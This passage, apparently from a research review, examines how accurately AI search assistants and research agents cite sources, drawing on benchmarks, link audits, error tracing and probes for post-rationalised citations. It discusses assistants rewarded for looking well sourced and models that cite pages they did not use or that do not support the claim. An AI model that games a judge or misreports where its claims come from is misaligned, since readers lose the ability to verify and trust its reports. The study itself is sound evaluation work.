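Users tended to prefer answers with more citations (β = 0.21). For about 800 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues also had a language model read the cited pages and classify each citation as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. The coefficients for supporting and irrelevant citations were similar (β = 0.29 and 0.27). All else equal, an answer with a one-unit lead in either kind has a 57% chance of winning. The number of contradicting citations had no significant effect.

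This is good evidence that users didn't penalise irrelevant citations, but weaker evidence that they liked them. The analysis is correlational, and users may have preferred answers with many links because those answers covered more of the topic. Many of the irrelevant citations were also hard to spot without opening the page and reading it closely, since they led to pages on a related subject or accompanied claims that went slightly beyond the source.

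The 2023 audit found a similar pattern. Of the four services, Bing Chat had the most precise citations and the lowest usefulness ratings, while YouChat had the least precise citations and the highest ratings. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between citation precision and usefulness, though the ratings differed by less than 0.3 points out of 5 and four services are very few for a correlation. They plausibly attribute the pattern to Bing Chat's tendency to copy from its sources, which made its citations accurate even when the copied text didn't answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, for example, it repeated statements about biological evolution.

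Training on votes like these would reward answers for looking well sourced. Suppose one version of an answer has three supporting links, and another adds three links to loosely related pages. Citation precision falls from 100% to 50%, but a model trained on the votes to predict what users like would probably score the second version higher. Finding a page that supports a claim takes more searching than finding one on the same subject, and the votes give almost no extra reward for it, so the assistant would learn to add links without checking them.

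Miroyan and colleagues don't show that any company trains its assistant this way. A developer could avoid the problem by having an automated judge score citations separately and deducting points for those that fail. The assistant would then learn to satisfy the judge, even when the judge is wrong.

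## Audits of long research reports

A deep research agent searches many times over several minutes and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer one. In *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark that Perplexity built from its users' requests, Perplexity's own agent took about four minutes per report and OpenAI's took half an hour. Perplexity's agent received an average of 779,000 tokens (word fragments) per report and produced about 9,000. The input total can count the same text more than once, but an agent still has to leave out most of what it reads.

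Sources are harder to cite correctly in long reports than in short answers. One report can contain more than 100 links. Often one model summarises search results, another writes notes from the summaries and a third turns the notes into a report. A claim can change or lose its link each time text passes from one model to the next.

Many claims also combine information from several pages. Suppose a report says that Norway spends twice as much per pupil as Italy, and links to a page about each country. A reader can confirm this from the two pages together, although the comparison appears on neither. An auditor who judges each link separately will mark both as failing to support the claim.

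### DeepResearch Bench

Three audits from 2026 use questions from the same benchmark, *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025). It contains 100 research tasks written by experts in 22 fields, half in English and half in Chinese. To score a report's citations, a judge model lists the statements with their linked pages, removes repeats of the same fact from the same page, and then reads each page to check whether it supports the statement. Du and colleagues call the share of supported statements "citation accuracy", which is a form of citation precision.

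Perplexity's research agent scored 90%, Grok's 84%, Gemini's 81% and OpenAI's 78%. Ordinary models with web search ranged from 39%, for one of Perplexity's reasoning models, to 94% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Du and colleagues also count supported statements per report. Gemini's agent averaged 111, OpenAI's 41, Perplexity's 31 and Grok's 8. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) recommends giving each report's length alongside these counts, because a longer report has room for more citations.

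### Working links that don't support the claim

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) found much lower support in reports by newer models. The researchers, at the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, had 14 models search the web and write cited reports on 130 questions from DeepResearch Bench and a second benchmark, BrowseComp. Software tested whether each linked page opened. A judge model then assessed whether the page was on the same subject as the sentence citing it and whether it supported the sentence's facts.

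| Model | Questions that produced a cited report | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 99% | 90% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Codex | 100% | 97% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 99% | 88% | 52% |
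| Pixtral Large | 17% | 100% | 65% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 95% | 83% | 45% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100% | 99% | 87% | 39% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30% | 81% | 61% | 34% |
| OSS-120B | 40% | 84% | 69% | 24% |

Almost all of GPT-5.4's links worked and 94% led to a relevant page, but fewer than half supported the claims they were cited for. A reader who opened a few links and saw pages on the right subject would probably trust the report too much. Newer models weren't always better. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 23 percentage points higher for support than Claude Opus 4.6.

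The scoring rules probably make support look worse than it is, so a support score of 48% doesn't mean that half of a report is false. When a passage has a link only at its end, the software applies that link to every unlinked sentence before it, even if it belongs only to the last one. The judge also checks each page separately, so the comparison between Norway and Italy would fail twice. Uncertain cases count as failures too. Onweller and colleagues adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but they don't report how often people agreed with it.

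### More searching, less support

The same researchers also limited how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make. The table shows how the share of supported claims changed.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: relevant | GPT-5.4: supports | Claude Opus 4.6: relevant | Claude Opus 4.6: supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100.0% | 78.6% | 100.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 45.9% | 92.3% | 74.4% |
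| 30 | 97.8% | 43.0% | 100.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 96.5% | 38.0% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 99.1% | 35.5% | 97.9% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 95.3% | 37.2% | 100.0% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 99.2% | 16.7% | 100.0% | 57.9% |

The shares of relevant pages and working links stayed above 92% throughout, but support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. The paper reports an average drop of "approximately 42%", which should be 42 percentage points, and the two models differ too much for an average to be useful. GPT-5.4's decline was uneven, with 33 points lost between 2 and 10 calls and about 20 between 100 and 150.

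Onweller and colleagues think the models had too much information to combine accurately. But a model that has read more pages may also write more comparisons and summaries, which this judge would often fail even when they were correct. They don't report how many citations each percentage is based on, and a report written after two calls may contain very few. The questions may also have differed from those in the main test, since Claude Opus 4.6 had lower relevance and support there than at any limit here. Support probably does fall with more searching, but it's unclear by how much.

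A report with a lower percentage of accurate citations can still contain more supported claims. If 11 of a short report's 14 citations support their claims, it scores 79%. A long report with 20 accurate citations out of 120 scores 17%, but it has nearly twice as many supported claims, along with 100 citations that don't support theirs.

### Invented pages and dead pages

A link can fail because the page has disappeared or because it never existed. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, used the Wayback Machine to tell the two cases apart. Their software requests each address and, if the request fails, looks for an archived copy. They count the page as dead if the archive has a copy from any date, and the address as invented if it has none.

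Refused requests don't count as failures, because many academic publishers block automated visitors. In a sample of refused pages opened in a real browser, 99.7% still existed.

The table covers 23,269 links from answers that Du and colleagues had collected for their benchmark.

| System | Links | Invented | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 641 | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,735 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
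| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,433 | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,609 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 402 | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Rao and colleagues report that research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for ordinary models with search. The difference comes from one product, Gemini's research agent, and may not apply to research agents in general. Gemini's agent supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links. It averaged 113 links per report, so a typical report had about 15 invented ones. OpenAI's agent averaged 41 links per report, with one or two invented, and invented a smaller share of its links than the average ordinary model.

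The archive is incomplete, so some real pages are counted as invented. The researchers call their rates lower bounds, but this error makes the rates too high. An invented address can also be counted as a dead page if the archive holds an error page for it. The evidence of invention is strongest for the four GPT models in the table, which together had about 110 failed links, none of them archived. If those pages had existed, the archive would probably have saved at least a few.

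Rao and colleagues used a separate set of 2,177 questions from experts in 32 fields to compare subjects. The share of links that failed for any reason ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. In medicine, it was 17.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures are an imperfect measure of citation reliability because, for OpenAI and Anthropic, the researchers took the addresses from response fields that list search results, which can include pages the answer never cited. Claude's high rate in medicine may therefore come from dead pages in its search results that it never cited.

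### How invented links can inflate a support score

An invented page can't support anything, but a benchmark may leave it out because there is no text to judge. Support scores would then be too high, as Rao and colleagues argue. The size of the error is easy to estimate if a benchmark does exclude such links:

true support = published support × (1 − share of invented links)

Suppose a Gemini report has 100 links, 13 of them invented, and the judge sees only the other 87. If the judge approves 81% of those, the published score would be 81%, but only about 70 of the 100 links would support their claims.

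The same calculation puts OpenAI's agent ahead of Gemini's. Gemini's score falls from the published 81.4% to 70.6%, and OpenAI's from the published 78.0% to 75.2%. The calculation assumes that an invented link is attached to as many statements as a real one.

If Du and colleagues counted unreachable pages as failures, Gemini's 81.4% already includes the invented links and needs no adjustment. About 94% of its citations to real pages would then have been accurate. Anyone comparing support scores needs to know how the benchmark treats pages that don't open.

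### Checking links before publication

Rao and colleagues also released urlhealth, a short program that tests whether a link works and searches the archive if the page is missing. They gave it to three models as a tool, so the models could check their links and replace bad ones before finishing an answer. On 435 questions, the share of dead or invented links fell sharply.

| Model | Before | After | Reduction |
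|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 26 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 79 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 6 times |

The exact reductions are doubtful. Another table in the paper classes 0.6% of GPT-5.1's links as dead and 1.8% as probably invented, or 2.4% in all. That table may include links the model generated and later removed, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. The program also couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links, usually because a site blocked it. In a browser check of similar links from the earlier test, 11% were dead. If that rate applies here, 1% or 2% of all the links could be dead without the program detecting it.

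A model also has to act on the tool's results. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged, in one case for 14 rounds. 7.5% of the links in its final answers still failed.

The program checks only that a page exists. A model could replace an invented link with a working one that doesn't support the claim, and Rao and colleagues didn't test for this. *DeepFact* (2026) describes an agent that goes further and investigates whether claims in research reports are true. On the paper's own test, the agent was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE, an earlier fact-checking method. A true claim can still have a bad citation, so a report's claims and citations both need checking.

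### Finding the step that caused an error

An audit of a finished report can't show whether the search, the notes or the final writing caused a mistake. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (*Who is the Agent to Blame?*, 2026) investigated this with three open-source systems whose internal records they could read: Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. These were the three highest-ranked open-source entries on the DeepResearch Bench leaderboard in May 2026.

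Each system divides the work among agents, which are models with separate tasks. A searcher extracts or summarises text from web pages, a researcher writes notes from that text, and an orchestrator directs the work and completes the report. MS-Agent also has a reporter that writes the first draft.

The researchers compare each sentence an agent writes with the material that agent received. If the material supports the sentence, they check whether the necessary citations came with it. This gives four types of error.

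| Error | What went wrong | Example from AI-Q |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | the agent's material doesn't fully support the sentence | instructions for a Google Cloud feature, with commands that aren't in the cited manual |
| Uncited input reliance | the agent used a note that had no citation | a claim about how to interpret financial models |
| Uncited output | the agent had a citation but left it out | a statement from Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter |
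| Insufficient citations | the agent cited only some of the sources it needed | figures from one World Bank report with a link to another |

Hirsch and colleagues trace an error in the finished report by first checking the agent that wrote the sentence containing it. If that agent handled its material correctly, they check the agent that supplied the material, and continue back until they find a mistake. They use the saved text of each web page, so later changes to the page don't affect the result.

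In one AI-Q report, the searcher summarised articles about a new US Space Force office for the region between Earth and the Moon. It included a claim that the office would put tracking data into shared databases, which was in none of the articles. The researcher repeated the claim and attached links to real articles. The orchestrator reported the claim accurately from the notes and kept the links. Only the searcher had made a mistake, but the final report cited real news coverage that didn't support the claim.

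Vaguer wording can also hide an error. The orchestrator turned the invented Google Cloud instructions into a general recommendation to schedule capacity. The false commands disappeared, but the advice still depended on a feature the researcher had made up.

The next table compares how often each agent made mistakes with how many of the final report's errors the method traced to it.

| System | Agent | Sampled output with a mistake | Share of final-report errors |
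|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| AI-Q | Searcher, summaries | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| AI-Q | Searcher, extracts | 3.8% | 0% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| MS-Agent | Researcher | 46.6% | 0% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, summaries | 0.9% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | 92.5% | 100% |
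| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | 50.0% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Searcher, summaries | 14.9% | 0% |

Agents did best when they worked from one page at a time. MS-Agent's searcher summarised single pages and made mistakes in 0.9% of sentences, while AI-Q's searcher combined several pages and made mistakes in 62%.

The orchestrators account for most of the final errors, partly because the tracing works backward from the end and stops at the first mistake it finds. If a researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its link, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator. Many of the researchers' mistakes also never reach the report. The 84.7% is therefore the share of errors in which AI-Q's orchestrator made the last mistake, and fixing the orchestrator alone might expose earlier mistakes.

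The type of error differed by system. Hallucinations made up about 31% of the final errors in AI-Q and 11% in MS-Agent, where most problems were missing or incomplete citations. Some of MS-Agent's citations were codes for its own internal notes, which readers can't open. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of errors were hallucinations, often a precise statistic cited to a page that didn't contain it. TrajectoryKit used a small model throughout, while the other two used stronger models as orchestrators. Hirsch and colleagues think this explains the difference, but they didn't test the same system with different models.

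These percentages are approximate because the tracing covered 20 questions and a judge model classified the errors. On 50 sentences from AI-Q, the model's label matched the human label 76% of the time.

### Two attempts to reduce the errors

Hirsch and colleagues tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One gave the orchestrator extracts from web pages in place of the researcher's notes. The other added an instruction not to use information without a citation.

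| Version | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Page extracts | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both changes raised recall by about five percentage points without lowering the quality score. The improvement is promising but uncertain, because each recall figure has a standard error of three to four points.

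With the added instruction, sentences without any citation fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors. Citation errors of all kinds fell only from 70% to 60% of the total, so other citation problems became a larger share. The orchestrator may have added links to many sentences without including every source they needed.

### Why the scores are so far apart

*DRACO* reports a citation quality score of 65% for its best system, well below most scores on DeepResearch Bench, but the two benchmarks measure different things. For each of the 100 tasks in *DRACO*, experts listed things a good report should contain or avoid. On average, about five items per task concern citations, mainly whether the report cites primary sources such as company filings or official documents. A report that cites an accurate news article could therefore lose points even if the article supports every sentence.

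The items also have different weights. Suppose a task gives 10 points for citing a company's accounts, gives 5 for citing the regulator, and deducts 10 for relying on an anonymous blog. A report that cites only the regulator gets 5 of 15 possible points, or 33%. But it satisfies two of the three items, by citing the regulator and avoiding the blog, so its unweighted pass rate is 67%. The best citation score in *DRACO* similarly rises from 65% to 76% when the items are unweighted.

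The tasks are also unusually difficult. Perplexity started with requests whose users had seemed unhappy with an answer, and the experts revised any task on which its own agent scored above 90%. Perplexity's agent still came first in every category. This result deserves some caution because Perplexity chose the tasks, although the revisions should have made them harder for its agent in particular. Overall scores were 15 to 24 points lower with GPT-5.2 as the judge than with Gemini 3 Pro, but the leading systems stayed in the same order.

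The table shows how four of these studies treat cases that often arise in long reports.

| Study | Range of scores | Claim with no link | Link to a secondary source that supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 39–94% | not counted | passes |
| Onweller and colleagues | 24–77% | judged against a later link in the passage, if there is one | passes |
| Hirsch and colleagues | 7–59% | fails if it needs a citation and no nearby link covers it | passes |
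| *DRACO* | 42–65% | depends on the task's list | may fail |

Claims without links make an especially large difference to scores. *DREAM* (2026) gave an open-source agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 a citation score of 4.8, mainly because the agent rarely linked its claims to sources. When Onweller and colleagues tested the same model, 54% of its citations supported the claims they were attached to. The two studies used different agents and questions, but a measure that penalises missing citations can give a very low score even when many of the existing ones are good.

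A good report can still have poor citations. TrajectoryKit and MS-Agent had similar quality scores, but only 7% of TrajectoryKit's claims that needed a citation had adequate support, compared with 28.5% of MS-Agent's. Readers who choose an agent by its overall ranking could therefore get a well-written report that they can't verify.

### Results for newer models

The support figures above are for models up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5. The benchmark measures how much of a subject a report covers, by building a map of related facts from Wikipedia and checking whether the report includes them. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 57%. A report could score well without a single link, so these results don't show whether newer models cite more accurately.

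There is better evidence that broken links have become less common. In the test by Onweller and colleagues, at least 94% of links worked for every model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and GPT-5.4 had one failure in 2,159 checks. In the study by Rao and colleagues, 18.5% of links from Gemini's 2025 research agent failed. The two teams tested different kinds of systems, so the figures don't measure the improvement exactly. Links still worked much more often than the linked pages supported the claims. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey from August 2026, found no benchmark that checks the claim, the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source together.

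## Whether the model used the source it cites

The audits can show that a page supports a sentence, but not that the model used the page. To find that out, researchers have to change what the model reads and see how the answer and its links change, or look at the model's internal calculations.

### Why support doesn't settle the question

A model may take a fact from a page, or it may post-rationalise by writing the fact from memory and then linking to a page that agrees. The finished answer can look the same either way. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful if the document supports the statement and also helped to cause it. Treating these two conditions separately is simpler, because a model can also draw on a page and misreport it. A page may also cause a statement only partly, as when a model half-remembers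 a date and becomes confident of it after reading the page.

A page that agrees with a claim is good evidence even if the model never used it, so a reader who only wants to confirm a fact may not care whether it did. That evidence is weaker if the model chose the page because it agreed. For example, the advice on nine pages might be to keep pets off a sprayed lawn for 24 hours, and on a tenth page, 2 hours. A model that produces "2 hours" from its training data and then searches for a match will cite the tenth page. The reader will find the claim there but won't learn that the other nine pages contradict it.

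If a system adds links after the text is finished, they can't show which sources the model used, although some may happen to lead to the right page. Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design. When a model writes citation markers along with its answer, the links could reflect what it used. Most of the experiments test systems of this type.

### Planting a phrase on the wrong page

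Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents. Their probe has three steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved documents and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a short phrase from a cited part of the answer, such as "Emperor Penguin", and add it to a document that the model hadn't cited for that phrase.
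3. The model answers the question again, and the researchers check whether it now cites the altered document for the phrase.

The stray words "Emperor Penguin" at the end of a document don't support a claim about penguins. A model that cites the document for such a claim is probably matching words rather than checking what the document says.

Command R+ cited the altered document in 12% of trials when the researchers altered a random document, 55% when they altered one that the model had cited for something else, and 57% when they altered one that it had judged relevant but hadn't cited. *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis (Guo, 2026), repeats the 57% as the upper end of the share of citations that current systems attach after the fact. But the figure covers only one model, documents that the researchers had altered to provoke the behaviour, and trials in which the phrase reappeared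 in the second answer.

### Adding a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the probe with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. They told it to end every sentence with exactly one citation. In one trial, they asked who plays the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words from the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its input.

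A model might cite the altered page even without the planted words, so Khan and Bhuyan subtract the rate at which that happens:

attributable rate = P(cites the page, words planted) − P(cites the page, words not planted)

The table gives this rate for their main test, in which they planted the words on a retrieved page that the answer hadn't cited. The last three columns cover versions of the same model that other researchers trained as search agents.

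| Questions | Qwen: citations that moved | Qwen: rate | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52 of 371 | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 64 of 433 | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The control made no difference to these figures, and Khan and Bhuyan could prove in advance that it wouldn't. Removing the planted words restores the original prompt exactly. Because they had set the model to always choose the most likely next word, the same prompt always gives the same answer, and the model hadn't cited the page in its original answer.

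The control matters much more when the words are planted on a page that the answer already cites for another sentence. If any citation of that page counts as a success, the rate without the planted words is 100%, because the researchers chose pages that the answer cited. With the planted words, the rate is 79% to 90%, which would look like strong evidence of post-rationalisation without the control, but the attributable rate is negative. Under a stricter rule, which counts only citations attached to the claim in question, the planted words raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points.

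RAGTruth's low rate could have two explanations. Its passages come from the general web, while the other three collections use Wikipedia, and its answers are longer. Khan and Bhuyan can't tell which difference matters, but the result is a good reason not to quote the rate from one collection as a property of the model.

### Why the two studies' figures differ

The missing control can't explain why Wallat and colleagues got 57% and Khan and Bhuyan got 14% on the same kind of questions. The 57% was also measured on documents that the model hadn't cited, so a control should have been close to zero there too.

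The citation format is a more likely reason. Command R+ can attach several documents to one phrase, so an altered document can gain a citation while the original keeps its own. In the later study, each sentence could have only one citation, so the altered page had to replace the original to be cited. Wallat and colleagues also used documents that Command R+ had marked as relevant, which probably made it more likely to cite them.

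They also counted only the trials in which the phrase reappeared in the second answer, which were 63% to 70% of the total, while Khan and Bhuyan counted every trial. Counting the excluded trials as failures would lower the 57% to between 36% and 40%, which is still far above 14%.

The studies agree much more closely when the words are added to a page from an unrelated question. Wallat and colleagues found 12%, and Khan and Bhuyan found 10.8% on Natural Questions. Most of the disagreement is therefore about pages on the right subject, where the format and the choice of page can affect the results more.

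### Does a moved citation show that the original was unfaithful?

The first Joker citation may have been faithful, even though the second, to the cartoon summary, was clearly a poor one. The model could have taken Ledger's name from the article about him and cited that article correctly, then cited the cartoon summary on the second attempt because of the planted words.

The probe tests how a model chooses a link, not where it got the answer. The table shows what would happen in four simplified cases.

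| | The model picks links by matching words | The model picks links by checking support |
|---|---|---|
| It took the answer from the cited page | The citation moves, but the original was faithful | The citation stays, and the original was faithful |
| It answered from memory | The citation moves, and the original was unfaithful | The citation stays, but the original was unfaithful |

In the table, the column determines whether the citation moves, but faithfulness depends on the row. The share of unfaithful citations could therefore be higher or lower than a measured rate of 14%. For example, a model that always answered from memory and then carefully found the best supporting page would score zero, even though all its citations would be unfaithful.

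The model reads the planted words before writing the second answer, so they may have influenced the sentence, which would make the new citation partly faithful. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing the altered passage could count as following instructions, since they told the model to use only the numbered passages and the altered one did contain the claim's words. They haven't checked by hand how often that explanation fits. It fits the Joker case badly, because "Heath Ledger plays the" breaks off before naming a role and a much better source was available.

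The probe is still useful because it shows that a few matching words can override a page that states the claim outright. A link is therefore weaker evidence of where a claim came from than it looks. But "post-rationalisation rate" is a misleading name for the result, and "susceptibility to planted words" would be more accurate.

### Rewards for correct answers

Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search are versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that their developers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and software adjusts it towards the ones that earn a reward. The main reward was for matching a known correct answer. R-Search was also rewarded for steps in its search.

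Two of the agents follow planted words about as often as the original model does. This is expected because nothing in the training discourages it. An agent that finds the right answer gets the full reward even if it links the answer to the wrong page. R-Search had higher rates on all four collections, but the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth, where it was 3 percentage points.

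The study had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 points, so it would probably have missed an improvement of 2 or 3 points. The agents had also learned to run several searches of their own, but Khan and Bhuyan gave them five fixed passages and an unfamiliar citation format. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 30% for the original model, possibly because it would normally have searched again. The result doesn't rule out that training improves citations when the agents search for themselves.

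### Changing the fact on the page

Wallat and colleagues suggested another test but didn't run it. If a citation is faithful, changing the relevant fact in the cited document should change the answer or the evidence behind it. Abbas, Zia and Windridge tried this with six open models in *Cited but Unused* (2026). They found a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. If the model gives the false number, it used the passages, and if it repeats the original, it relied on memory.

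After such an edit, the smaller of the two Qwen models discussed most below said that Apple released the first iPhone in 1967, which was wrong but matched its source. For a question about the Seljuk Empire, the passages gave a false date of 1866, but the model repeated its earlier answer of 1037 and still cited two of the passages.

| Model | Claims from memory | Of those, with a citation |
|---|---|---|
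| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 1.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 6.5% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 8.3% | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8.2% | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 13.3% | 50 of 56 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 15.7% | 66 of 70 |

The four larger models were about as likely to cite a source for a claim from memory as for a claim from the passages, so a link was almost no help in telling the two apart.

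This is a better test of use than planting because it changes the fact, not just the wording around it. But it shows only whether the model follows its memory or the page when the two disagree, and in ordinary use they usually agree. The rate also depends on how far the researchers moved the date. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was 4.6% when the false date was 2 to 5 years off, 8.2% at 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, so the smallest change probably gives the fairest estimate.

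The model with 14 billion parameters gave a more helpful answer in about a quarter of all its trials. It gave the false date from the passages, but added the date it remembered and warned that the source looked wrong. The model with 7 billion parameters did this once. Abbas and colleagues count such answers as using the passages.

At first the researchers changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" still revealed the year. Correcting this lowered the rate for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 18.7% to 8.2%. Between 19% and 24% of trials gave no result because the answer contained neither number.

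Abbas and colleagues also tested whether software that checks support could pick out the claims made from memory. It did no better than guessing. They explain that a model answering from memory chooses a page that agrees with its answer, so a support check is bound to pass. That argument is sound for ordinary use, but it can't explain this result, because the researchers had removed the true number from every passage. The cited passage therefore never contained the number in a claim from memory, but it did contain the number in 96.5% of the other cited claims. A plain search for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, but the software missed the mismatched dates. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of software overlooks wrong dates, but it doesn't show that support checks fail for the reason the researchers give.

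### Taking a page away

Another approach is to remove a page and see whether the claim becomes less likely. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and multiplying these gives the probability that it would write a whole sentence. Guo defines the effect of a document d on a claim c as:

effect = P(c, with d present) − P(c, with d removed)

If the effect is large, the model depended on the document. A small effect is much harder to interpret. In this invented example, two pages, A and B, both say corn gluten meal stops weed seeds from sprouting. Each figure is the probability that the model writes the claim.

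| Pages the model receives | The model doesn't know the fact | The model already knows it |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| A only | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| B only | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.85 |

In the middle column, removing either A or B alone lowers the probability by 0.02, so neither page seems to matter. Removing both lowers it by 0.70, so the model depended heavily on having at least one of them. This problem is common for search assistants because web searches often return several pages with the same facts.

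*ContextCite* (2024) reduces the problem by removing many random combinations of sources and estimating each source's average effect. In the example, A adds 0.02 when B is present and 0.68 when B is absent, so its average effect is 0.35, and B's is the same. (*ContextCite* uses a transformed probability, so its numbers would differ.) In one case, the method needed 32 combinations for a text with 98 sentences, because a few sentences usually account for most of the effect. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation needed to remove sources one at a time, for example by using a smaller model to discard unlikely sources first, but loses some accuracy.

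Averaging doesn't help with the right-hand column, where the model can produce the fact with little help from either page and A's average effect is 0.025. The model may still have used the pages despite this small effect. Abbas and colleagues found 220 claims that the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters could produce without any passages. When they changed the passages to make the claims false, the model followed the false version in 191 of those cases.

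Removal did poorly when Abbas and colleagues compared it with their own results. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random claim from the model's memory as more suspicious than a random claim from the passages, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Removing one passage at a time scored 0.54 to 0.67, depending on the model. *ContextCite*, which they ran on one model, scored 0.51. Guo also names the model's memory and duplicate documents as the main reasons removal misleads. The thesis estimates each one's share of a gap but describes that gap inconsistently, so the shares aren't reliable.

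### Looking inside the model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct decides whether to add a citation. They gave it a simple question, such as the capital of Uganda, along with one document. In one run the document stated the answer, and in the other it stated a similar fact about something else. The instructions were to cite the document only if it was relevant.

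As a model processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers, called activations, at each word in each of its layers. Activation patching copies some of these numbers from one run into the other and leaves everything else alone. If copying numbers from the run with the relevant document makes the model cite in the run with the irrelevant one, those numbers carry information that matters for citing.

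To measure the effect, van Dort and Heuss compared the model's scores for two possible next characters, the bracket that opens a citation and the full stop that ends the sentence. Suppose the bracket scores 4 points higher than the full stop with the relevant document and 2 points lower with the irrelevant one, a difference of 6 points. If a patch raises the bracket to 1 point above the full stop with the irrelevant document, it has restored 3 of those 6 points, or half of the effect.

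The model starts by matching names. In the first of its 32 layers, it processes "Uganda" in the document, and that information then reaches "Uganda" in the question. Changing the activations at "Uganda" in the question was enough to switch the citation on or off, even though the question was worded the same in both runs.

Layers 10 to 20 then combine many signals. The model seems to need several of them at once, since disrupting a single component in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the citation effect, while restoring any one component typically brought back only 10% to 30%. Later layers turn the result into a choice between the bracket and the full stop.

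If the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it, the activations at the answer itself ("Kampala") should be among the most important to the citation decision, but they weren't. Van Dort and Heuss infer that citing may be a partly separate process that runs alongside answering. This is plausible and would explain why planted words work so well, but they didn't trace how the model produces the answer, so they can't say how much the two processes have in common.

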